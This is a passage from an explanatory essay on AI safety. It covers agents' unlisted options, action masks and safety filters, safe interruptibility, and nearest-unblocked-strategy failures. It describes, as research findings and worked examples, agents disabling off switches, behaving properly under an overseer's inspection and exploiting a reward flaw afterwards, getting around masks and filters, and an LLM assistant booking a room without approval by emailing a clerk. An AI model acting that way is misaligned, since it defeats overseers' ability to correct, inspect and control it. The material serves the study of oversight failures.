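One of Grant and Quiggin's example decisions is whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston. If the cook has never considered it, the omelette calculation is still safe, because the insurance has nothing to do with eggs. The water test fails the first condition, because breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is worth 4.8 if the cook hasn't tested the egg and has no plan for a ruined omelette, but 6 if the cook has tested it and seen it sink. The contributions can't be separated when the new choice changes what the old ones lead to or competes with them.

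Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". When they hold, telling someone about an option she has overlooked only gives her more to think about. Otherwise, this may make her better off. She can't be certain that she has overlooked anything, but past surprises may give her good reason to suspect that she has.

### What to believe after discovering an act

Once the cook hears about the water test, its value depends on how reliable it is. If some good eggs float too, the cook will throw them away. When a fraction *f* of good eggs float, the test is worth 5.8 − 0.8*f*. It beats breaking the egg into the bowl, with the restaurant as a fallback, only if fewer than a quarter of good eggs float. The cook's earlier beliefs about whether the egg is rotten include nothing about floating.

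In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for updating beliefs after the discovery of a new act or consequence, which they called reverse Bayesianism. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each act would have. Such discoveries add states, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules them out. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Adding a third act gives 2³ = 8, because each old state splits according to what the new act would do. Adding a third consequence instead gives 3² = 9, including five states that the person had not imagined.

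Under reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same. If the discovery of an act splits a state with a probability of 40% in two, the probabilities of the two parts must add up to 40%. The discovery of a consequence adds new states, and the probabilities of the old states all shrink by the same proportion. If the new states receive 10% in total, old probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%.

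Discovering a new act therefore doesn't change the ranking of the old ones, since each old act has the same chance of each consequence as before. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide the 40% between its two parts, and the value of the new act depends on that division. The cook must keep the 80% chance that the egg is good, but may believe anything about how many good eggs float.

Binmore deals with this gap by not assigning precise probabilities to new distinctions. The cook's old beliefs imply only that the chance of an egg being good and floating is between 0 and 80%. If rotten eggs always float, the water test is worth between 5 and 5.8. Binmore proposes using a weighted average of the upper and lower limits. With equal weights, the chance is 40% and the test is worth 5.4, so the cook should ignore the glass and use the bowl. This rule favours the familiar act here only because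 the limits are so far apart. A little experience with floating eggs would guide the choice better than either rule.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism is attractive under the assumptions its advocates make, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of a new possibility can bear on how likely the old ones are. For instance, a cook who learns that eggs can have hairline cracks may look at the sixth egg again and decide it is more likely to be rotten.

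### Theorems about a fixed action set

For a theorem about an agent that maximises expected utility, a coarse description of the environment is harmless if its averages are right. In the hotel example, Rob could divide Alice's possible opinions into any number of levels, and proposing the hotel would still be worth 18. Correct averages do not make a coarse or incomplete action set harmless. For example, "propose and wait" may include versions in which the agent copies itself elsewhere, as Nayebi's assistant could. A proof that the agent will wait therefore establishes safety only if every version it might choose is safe. Under Grant and Quiggin's conditions, a designer could ignore missing actions that concern entirely separate matters, but not a way to disable or get around an off switch, because that changes what happens when someone presses the switch.

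## Can a designer list everything an agent can do?

To list an agent's actions, a designer first has to decide what counts as one action. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, pedal movements or choices of destination, and each definition produces a different list. Philosophers have the same problem when they say that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, because they also need to say which options she is comparing.

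### What counts as an option?

The expected utility formula can't determine what an agent's options are, because it gives a value to any proposition. Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" would have a very high expected utility, but nobody can choose it now. Hedden wants a list of options that meets three conditions. The agent must be able to do everything on it, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same list.

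Ordinary acts don't meet these conditions. In Hedden's example, a hiker called Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could get across, but she isn't sure of it. Suppose crossing is worth 10, going home is worth 4, falling in is worth −20, and she gives herself a 60% chance of success. If "cross the creek" is an option, it is worth 10, because the formula counts only the outcomes in which she crosses. "Decide to cross" is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she should go home. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make, not the acts she hopes will follow.

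Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that no list can meet all three conditions. Whatever Jane is thinking, someone else could have exactly the same thoughts just before being hit by a bus she hasn't seen. That person has no time to carry out any decision, so she has no options. If people with the same thoughts must have the same options, Jane has none either, and neither does anyone else. Koon therefore gives up that condition and accepts that what an agent can do depends partly on the world outside her head. For Koon, an option specifies how the agent will use every muscle and mental faculty under her control over the next moment. Koon admits that the full list would be too long to write out.

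Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, keeps the idea that options are decisions but denies that the agent must be able to describe them. A marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle but could not describe the differences. Schwarz compares such choices to a robot's motor commands. Each command is just a label to the robot, which learns from experience what tends to follow it. Suppose one command always moves the robot left on a dry floor, but works only half the time on a slippery one. If the robot thinks the floor has a 40% chance of being slippery, it should expect the command to move it left with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If it learns that the floor is slippery, its beliefs about what the command does change and the probability falls to 50%, but its list of commands stays the same.

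### Options the agent doesn't know about

These accounts treat unknown abilities differently. The can-collecting robot from earlier could unplug a fridge to charge itself but doesn't realise this. Under Hedden's conditions, a decision that the robot doesn't believe it can make is not one of its options, and the robot is not irrational to overlook it. For Koon, the arm movements that would pull out the plug are options, because the robot can make them. Koon accepts that a theory of rational choice will then sometimes fail to guide an agent, because its best option may be one it is unaware of. On Schwarz's account, the robot already chooses between motor commands that include these, but it doesn't know that they would free a socket.

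The right list for a safety guarantee depends on the type of proof. A list like Hedden's may be enough for an incentive guarantee until the agent learns more, but an incapacity guarantee needs a list closer to Koon's.

Schwarz thinks that simplified lists usually do little harm, since the missing details would rarely change which option is best. That is reasonable for everyday advice, which only has to be right most of the time, but a safety guarantee is also meant to hold in the rare cases where those details change the answer.

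### One agent at three levels

Now suppose Rob, the hotel assistant, runs on a language model. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. Other software treats some of this text as tool calls, which are commands to other programs. Rob has tools for searching hotels, sending emails and booking rooms, but the booking tool works only after Alice approves.

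| Level | What Rob can do | Can the designer list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Write any sequence of tokens from the vocabulary | Yes |
| Tool calls | Search, send an email, book with approval | Yes, if Rob can't add or change tools |
| Effects | Whatever the text and the tool calls bring about | No |

Rob emails a hotel to ask whether it has a room for Alice on Friday. The clerk takes this as a request, reserves a room and charges the card the hotel has on file. The designer may have proved that no tool call can book a room without Alice's approval, but Rob's email led the clerk to book one without it.

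The designer's list of tool calls left out an action, "book through the clerk". A list of tokens would have left out nothing, because Rob could always write the email. At that level, the designer's mistake was to put the chance of a booking after such an email at zero, when it was perhaps 90%. An action omitted at one level is therefore a wrong transition probability at another. Koen Holtman's complete list of commands had the same weakness.

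Researchers who train such agents use similar definitions. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) divides an agent's actions into all possible token sequences and a fixed set of tool calls with their arguments. Even the fixed set is enormous if an argument can be the text of an email. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) points out that existing tool-using models choose only tokens from their own vocabulary, and proposes adding actions that operate directly on an outside environment. A designer would have to add these actions to the list.

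The definitions also make assumptions about what actions do. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, assume that ordinary text leaves the outside world unchanged and that only special actions, such as tool calls, can alter it. That assumption is harmless when the agent is solving a maths problem, but it is false if Rob tells Alice that the hotel will hold a room for anyone who phones before noon, and she phones. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a tool call may also change the tools themselves. If Rob can edit its email tool, "send an email" may do something different tomorrow, even though the list of tool calls looks the same.

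Halpern and colleagues note that an agent that knows all its actions can use standard methods to learn what they do, which is one advantage of starting from the complete list of tokens. One of these methods, RMAX, treats every action the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps experimenting until it has learned what its actions do. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ messages of 20 tokens, which is too many to try. A designer could test a sample or sort the messages into kinds, such as "emails that ask a question", but the harmful message may be an untested one of a kind that is usually harmless. Rob doesn't have to search the whole list to find it, because training has made sensible messages far more likely than random ones.

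The list of tokens also covers only what the model writes. Running any program has physical effects too, and hardware can use such effects, as the evolved oscillator did.

### Chess on a board and chess in a room

How well a designer can predict an agent's effects depends on the domain it acts in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls a domain "rich" if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily prove from its known rules that a particular result can't be achieved. He argues that almost all real-world domains are rich, because most things in the world affect many others.

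As a board game, chess gives White 20 possible first moves, and the rules specify exactly what each one does. But a player in a real room who would do anything to win could also annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, swap pieces when nobody is looking, or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat.

A chess program that can only print moves can't do most of these things, but it could still choose moves that are likely to confuse a particular opponent, an effect the rules of chess don't describe. So the room gives more options to an agent that can do more than print moves, and it also gives the listed moves effects that aren't in the rules.

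Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses agents whose strategies people can't fully foresee. One reason may be that the agent is more skilled than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess at least as well. But a less capable agent could also surprise people by searching among strategies that they find hard to think about.

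In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise an agent's strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see why a sketch of an air conditioner should work. Even a complete list of such an agent's plans would not be enough, because the people checking it could read the dangerous plan without realising what it would do.

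The working version of Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than "almost all" suggests. As a precaution, he recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that people could not foresee a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are as limited as reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. This is consistent with many domains turning out to be manageable.

### Blocking one plan and getting the next

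Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why dealing with bad options one at a time, as designers notice them, can fail. If an agent's highest-scoring plan is harmful and its designers penalise that plan, the agent switches to the next highest. The new plan will often be a close substitute, because whatever made the first one score well is likely to make similar plans score well too.

In Arbital's example, an AI tries to make people happy, and its programmers subtract 100 points for each kind of drugging they discover. With some invented scores, the case looks like this:

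| Plan | No penalty | Penalty if the AI gives heroin | Penalty if the AI gives any such drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes and organise files | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 85 | 85 | −15 |
| Pay someone else to give people heroin | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Best plan** | Heroin | Cocaine | Pay someone else |

Raising the penalty from 100 points to a million would not change the best plan in any column. A penalty lowers only the scores of the plans it covers, so the jokes are the best plan only if they outscore every plan it doesn't cover.

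The order in which the AI thinks of these plans also matters. If it has thought only of jokes and heroin, the first penalty makes it go back to telling jokes, and the programmers may conclude they have solved the problem. In Arbital's story, the AI goes back to helpful chores for a while, until it becomes more capable and thinks of something else.

One real case is a 1981 tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. *Nature of Heuristics III* (Lenat, 1983) describes how Lenat's program EURISKO found a winning design. The game's designers had run their own computer analysis, which favoured a fleet of about 20 huge ships. EURISKO entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about five, which left 81 against 15.

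The organisers then changed the rules for 1982. In a companion paper, Lenat explains that one of EURISKO's tricks was to swap damaged warships with supply ships at the rear. The organisers made this swap slower. Lenat says that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. EURISKO won again in 1982.

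The 1982 fleet as a whole was not a close substitute for the old one, because most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. A designer who looked only for fleets similar to the blocked one would have missed it. Lenat also helped the program. He checked its ideas about every 12 hours of running time, threw out the bad ones, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

### When a complete list is possible

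According to Arbital, close substitutes are likely to keep appearing only if the agent searches for ways to meet its goal, the domain is rich, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe, considered purely as a game, is not rich. It has nine squares, so there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders to fill them in, and a computer can check them all. If designers penalise playing in the centre, the agent can't find another square that is just as good strategically, because the centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three, and each edge square on two.

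Chess is too big to check in this way, but its rules define winning exactly, so designers don't have to keep correcting the definition. Some practical systems are also narrow. A heating controller with eleven temperature settings has eleven outputs, and an engineer can test each one. In all these cases, the designer also has to make sure the agent can't act outside the narrow domain, because, as Arbital warns, even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a computer in the real world.

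People disagree more about whether future agents will search widely for higher scores. A commenter on Arbital's article thinks that sensible developers won't build a score-maximising AI and then add penalties for bad plans, because that design looks hopeless for many other reasons. The article's author replied that even a system built to do what people approve of would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options. If the commenter is right, no competent developer would build the machine in the drug example.

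Language models don't fall clearly into either group. A model that has learned only to imitate human text does not compare every possible email and send the one with the highest score. But Zhang and colleagues describe a further stage of training that adjusts the model to earn as much reward as possible over many steps. That training is a search for behaviour that scores well, even if the finished model does little searching itself.

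Designers might also avoid listing every bad option by having the agent learn from a few examples. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they have to add another rule. Armstrong suggests having the robot treat these rules as examples and infer from them that it shouldn't break vases.

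One reader of the post was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for each colour. Another replied that this helps only when the rule the designers want is the simplest one that fits the training data. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get them to press the button" may be simpler than "do what they want", and it fits the robot's experience just as well.

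## What do agents learn about actions that are blocked in training?

If designers penalise bad plans one at a time, an agent can switch to another that they haven't penalised. Designers can instead use an action mask, a filter that stops a learning agent from choosing certain actions in certain states. While the mask is on, it gives an incapacity guarantee against any harm that only those actions could cause. If the mask is later removed or fails, the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned about the blocked actions during training, which may be nothing.

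### One blocked action out of four

Many masks are used for efficiency rather than safety. Games often have far more actions than a player can use at any one moment (the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080), and a mask keeps the agent from wasting its training on impossible moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2022) uses an agent with four actions to show how masking affects learning.

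The agent gives each action a score, which starts at 1. Softmax, the formula used earlier for a noisily rational human, turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of action a, written P(a), is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Equal scores give each of the four actions a probability of 25%. Suppose the agent learns by a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, and that it picks action 1 and earns a reward of 1. The gradient gives the change to make to each action's score. For the action the agent picked, the change is the reward times 1 − P(a), where P(a) is the action's probability. For every other action, it is the reward times −P(a). The score of action 1 therefore rises by 0.75, and the other scores fall by 0.25 each.

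If a mask blocks action 3, it replaces that action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before softmax is applied. The other three actions then each have a probability of about 33%. The last two rows of the table show the result of adding the masked gradient to the scores and then removing the mask.

| | Action 1 (picked) | Action 2 | Action 3 (masked) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
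| Starting score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Score after one masked update | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Probability if the mask then goes | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The gradient for action 3 is exactly zero because the number that replaced its score doesn't depend on the score, so training never corrects that score directly. In this example, the score stays at 1 while the scores of actions 2 and 4 fall. Without the mask, the agent would therefore pick the blocked action more often than either of them.

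Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is a correct policy gradient for the agent with its mask on, but their proof doesn't cover the agent after the mask is removed. In a neural network, the actions' scores share most of their weights, so a blocked action's score can change when training adjusts the others. That change doesn't reflect how good or bad the blocked action is.

### Taking the mask away

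Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when a trained agent's mask is removed. Their agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources and takes them back to a base, earning a point for each pickup and each delivery. At every turn, the agent chose a map square to give an order to. Usually only two squares held a unit that could take orders, and the mask blocked the rest.

| Map | Points with the mask | Points without it | Orders to invalid squares per game, without it |
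|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasted at most 200 turns, so on the two largest maps the agents wasted most of their turns. They still did much better than chance. On the 16 × 16 map, they sent about 35 orders per game to valid squares, while an agent choosing squares at random would have sent one or two.

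The usual alternative to a mask is to penalize each invalid action. Agents trained this way usually took almost no invalid actions, but on the three larger maps they earned at most one point per game because they rarely found the resources. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask. A penalty teaches the agent which actions are invalid only after it tries them, and a large map has too many to try.

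These masks marked moves that were invalid, not dangerous. An order to an empty square only wasted a turn. If each of those 165 orders had been harmful, a score of 17 points would not have been reassuring.

### A mask that also blocked lava

Masks can also be used for safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes masks that allow an agent only actions verified as safe. Of the papers covered here, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the removal of such a mask. Its mask allowed only actions that were both possible and safe. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the mask blocked crafting without materials and stepping into lava.

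Three types of network scored 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with the mask, but all three scored −0.9 without it. The researchers' explanation is that the mask had always determined which actions were allowed, so the networks did not need to learn the difference. The networks' internal representations of states where an action was allowed and states where it was not remained very similar, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

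This result is much worse than Huang and Ontañón's, perhaps because wasting turns does more harm in a survival game. It is also weak evidence about danger, because the averages mix safety failures with incompetence. An agent that achieves nothing and loses nine points of health scores −0.9, even if it never touches lava.

Zabounidis and colleagues fixed most of the problem by also training the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. When they replaced the real mask with these predictions, the best type of network scored 43.2. However, the network learns to predict the designer's list, so if the designer didn't know that an action was dangerous, the predicted mask would allow it too.

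Training without any mask has a different cost. An agent in a corridor learns that "go downstairs" does nothing there. The same network weights also control its behaviour at staircases, so the action becomes less likely at staircases the agent has not reached yet. The researchers prove, under certain conditions, that its probability there is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total reduction in the action's score so far. With 43 actions, a K of 5.5 is enough to push this below 0.01%. In Craftax, the probability of going downstairs fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, although the agents later recovered. The same effect could suppress a safe action that is rarely useful in training, such as asking for help when nobody is usually there to answer.

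### Interruptions that the agent should not learn from

A human supervisor can also block actions as they come up. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its job, going outside is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 (ignoring the time it takes to get there), so it learns to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

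Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. After someone presses the button, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. They call an agent safely interruptible if, as θ rises towards 1, its own policy still comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

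Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the weight given to the future. The formula assumes that the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. The warehouse robot therefore values being outside at 1, because the best thing it could do there is carry a box. Another method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that actually comes next. Half the time that is a shutdown, so Sarsa values being outside at 0.5.

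Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, rather than the one the interruption imposed. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the result extends to methods that search directly for a good policy.

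### Four ways to respond to a block

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers both masks and interruptions with a single model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary MDP a rule that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the agent's policy and the current state. The rule can describe a mask, a supervisor who takes over, a damaged motor, or even an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

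They tested four learning methods in two small grid worlds adapted from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal, unless the agent first takes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards each of the agent's actions has a 90% chance of being replaced by a random one, usually leading away from the goal.

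| Learning method | What it uses to judge an action's future value | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that actually happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward each whole policy earns | Yes | No |

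Virtual Sarsa is in effect Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa. Both this method and Q-learning calculate future values as if the agent will always take the actions it chooses, so they assign no value to a button that prevents interruptions. Empirical Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimates. Evolution strategies test many versions of a policy and repeatedly shift it toward those that score well, so the policy can keep any behavior that avoids interruptions and raises the score.

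The results were mostly consistent between training runs, although some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch world. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate that made training unstable.

A designer would want the agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, but none of the four methods did both. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes get both by choosing what the agent records. If a Q-learning agent records the action it chose while drunk, instead of the random one that replaced it, it learns about drunkenness as part of its world and will avoid the whisky. For interruptions, it can still record the action that replaced its choice.

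Suppose a learning car chooses to drive off the road, and a supervisor steers it back and lets it earn its usual point. If the car records its own choice, it will learn that driving off the road is worth a point. A similar problem can arise with a shield, a filter that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state according to a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that an agent behind a shield should learn from the action that was carried out, not only from the one it proposed.

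### Passing the inspection

Langlois and Everitt built a third environment to test an overseer who inspects the policy. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more. Before the agent acts in reality, the overseer runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses three points.

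| Policy | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, overseer aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest agent | Reality | Behaves properly | Behaves properly | 1.8 |

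(The averages follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of ending up in the wrong place.)

Evolution strategies found the policy that scores best, which is to behave well during the inspection and exploit the flaw afterwards. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the overseer caught it nearly every time. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four algorithms, despite their low scores, because they make the mistake in the reward obvious.

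Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which another agent learned to exploit weaknesses in a trained filter, producing inputs that made it wrongly allow the agent's actions.

### The agent has to try the action

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa all require that every action actually happen infinitely often in every state. Ordinarily, an agent can meet this condition by sometimes choosing at random. Langlois and Everitt point out that random choices are not enough when something can change the agent's actions, because a block may stop every attempt at an action.

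This is why Orseau and Armstrong don't let θ equal 1 from the start. Under one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n and ignores the button with probability 1/√n, so the button fails 1% of the time on the 10,000th visit. If the agent has four actions and someone presses the button on every visit, the chance that it tries any particular action on the nth visit is at least 1/(4n). The expected number of tries is therefore at least about 2.4 in the first 10,000 visits and 3.6 in the first million, and it grows without limit.

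In Langlois and Everitt's inspection experiment, random exploration also let the agent try the blocked action. The simulated agent picked something other than "exploit" about 7% of the time, and the overseer then let the real agent take any action. The Q-learning agent could therefore learn that exploiting the flaw in reality was worth three points.

A mask that never fails breaks the condition. Suppose a state has an allowed action worth 5 and a blocked action whose estimated value starts at 10. Q-learning uses the larger number, so it keeps steering the agent towards this state, and the estimate is never corrected because the agent can't try the blocked action. A designer can prevent this by taking the maximum over allowed actions only. That gives correct values while the mask is on, but the blocked action's estimate is still 10, so the agent will choose it if the mask comes off. If the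 estimate had started at 0, the agent would choose the allowed action instead. When values are stored in a simple table, the agent's behavior without the mask therefore depends on an arbitrary starting number.

It is reasonable to let an agent try a merely unwise action a few times to obtain a proof, but if the action could kill somebody, the proof requires the agent to do what the mask is there to prevent.

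### Ignoring a block or adapting to it

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that interruptions are needed for some other reason, such as rain. Under these assumptions, the best policy for a world without interruptions is a good one to learn. But designers may block an action because the reward for it is wrong.

Suppose the designers of the can-collecting robot accidentally set the penalty for a rescue at one point instead of three. Searching on a low battery is now worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 points over the next hour, more than the 1 point for waiting. A supervisor therefore steps in whenever the robot tries to search on a low battery. If enough attempts get through for Q-learning to work, the robot will learn that searching is worth 1.4 points. It won't resist the supervisor, but it will go searching as soon as the supervisor leaves. A robot that adapts to the block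 will learn that a low battery is worth only 1 point while the supervisor is around. It would then gain 0.4 points by getting rid of the supervisor, and would do so if that lost it fewer than 0.4 points.

An agent that ignores a block does not resist it, but it keeps a policy suited to a world without the block, so it needs the block for as long as the reward is wrong. An agent that adapts to the block may become safe without it, or may learn to get around it, depending on which is easier. Ignoring a block also makes planning harder. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people shut a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should plan for this and not leave a job half done. They think handling such predictable shutdowns may need a completely different solution.

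It is not clear which group today's language models belong to. Developers often train them with policy gradient methods, which the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, in one extra experiment, where the environment made an action less likely the more strongly the agent preferred it. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four methods, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work.

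### Should the block stay on?

Robotics researchers disagree about what should happen to a safety filter after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy behind a filter if the filter prevents every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible. The result applies to the agent and the filter together, so the same filter has to stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because its robots learn to avoid plans that the filter would keep interrupting.

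*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Discarding the shield is safe only if the agent has learned to avoid the blocked actions, and a zero gradient for those actions does not directly teach it to. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a shielded agent never experiences some situations, and proposes lifting the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe. Lifting it gradually gives developers a chance to notice a problem early, but also exposes the agent to the danger while it is still learning.

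Other researchers try to make the agent itself safer while the filter is on. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes two earlier methods, CBF-RL and Safety Filtering While Training, that include the filter's corrections in the agent's reward, for example by penalising the agent each time the filter corrects it. This supplies the learning signal that a mask leaves out. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid correction, which is harmless if the agent can do so only by acting safely. If the agent can also fool the filter or switch it off, the penalty encourages that too. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) instead alternates training steps that improve the task with steps that correct unsafe outputs.

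Safety training can leave a lot of risk when no filter blocks unsafe actions. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of simulated episodes. Adding a shield to filter its actions cut this to 6.1%. The policy was trained without the shield, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an agent trains with a filter and then loses it.

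### Masking a reward instead of an action

*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) reverses the usual order by letting an agent learn the value of a bad behaviour before suppressing it. The agents play Coup, a card game in which players can lie about the cards they hold. Each agent keeps separate value estimates for winning, catching lies, lying successfully, and tricking opponents into false accusations. It normally adds these up to choose a move. The mask gives each estimate a weight, and setting the weight for lying to zero removes that estimate from the total.

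For example, suppose a bluff is worth 4 for its effect on winning and 1 for the lie itself, and an honest move is worth 4.5 for its effect on winning. The agent bluffs when it counts the reward for lying, since 5 is more than 4.5, but makes the honest move when the weight for lying is zero. If the bluff's effect on winning were worth 4.8, the agent would bluff even with a zero weight. A zero weight removes only the separate reward for lying, so lies that help the agent win may continue. A negative weight would discourage those as well.

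Keane and colleagues report that their agents became more honest and could still win. This approach avoids untrained scores because the agent learns about the behaviour before anyone suppresses it. However, the agent has to practise the behaviour first, which is acceptable for lying in a card game but not for stepping into real lava. The agent can also still lie if the mask is removed.

### Masks written in words

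A language model can also receive its mask as text. In *VAM* ("verbalized action masking"; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt describes a chess position and lists the moves the model may choose. If the model picks a move that isn't on the list or answers in the wrong format, it gets a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

Unlike an ordinary mask, this one leaves the blocked moves available, so the model can choose one and learn from the penalty. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three answers earn 0.5 each and a fourth picks a blocked move and gets −1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so the fourth answer scores −1.73 and the others score 0.58 each, and training makes the fourth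 answer less likely. If no answer in the group picks a blocked move, the group provides no signal about those moves.

The mask was meant for exploration, not safety. If none of the model's answers contained the best move, the researchers removed the moves it had already tried from the list and asked again. This made the model consider moves it would otherwise have neglected. On 10,000 chess puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the mask.

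The procedure teaches the model to follow the list, not to avoid particular moves. A decent move can earn a reward in one round and a penalty in the next, after the researchers have crossed it off the list. This lets a designer change the permitted actions without retraining, but the model's good behaviour depends on someone supplying the right list. The tests always gave the model a list of legal moves, so they don't show what it would do without one. A list of forbidden tool calls in Rob's prompt would have the same weakness as any other mask, since it could forbid "book a room" and still let Rob email the clerk.

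## What have AI systems done with options that their tests left out?

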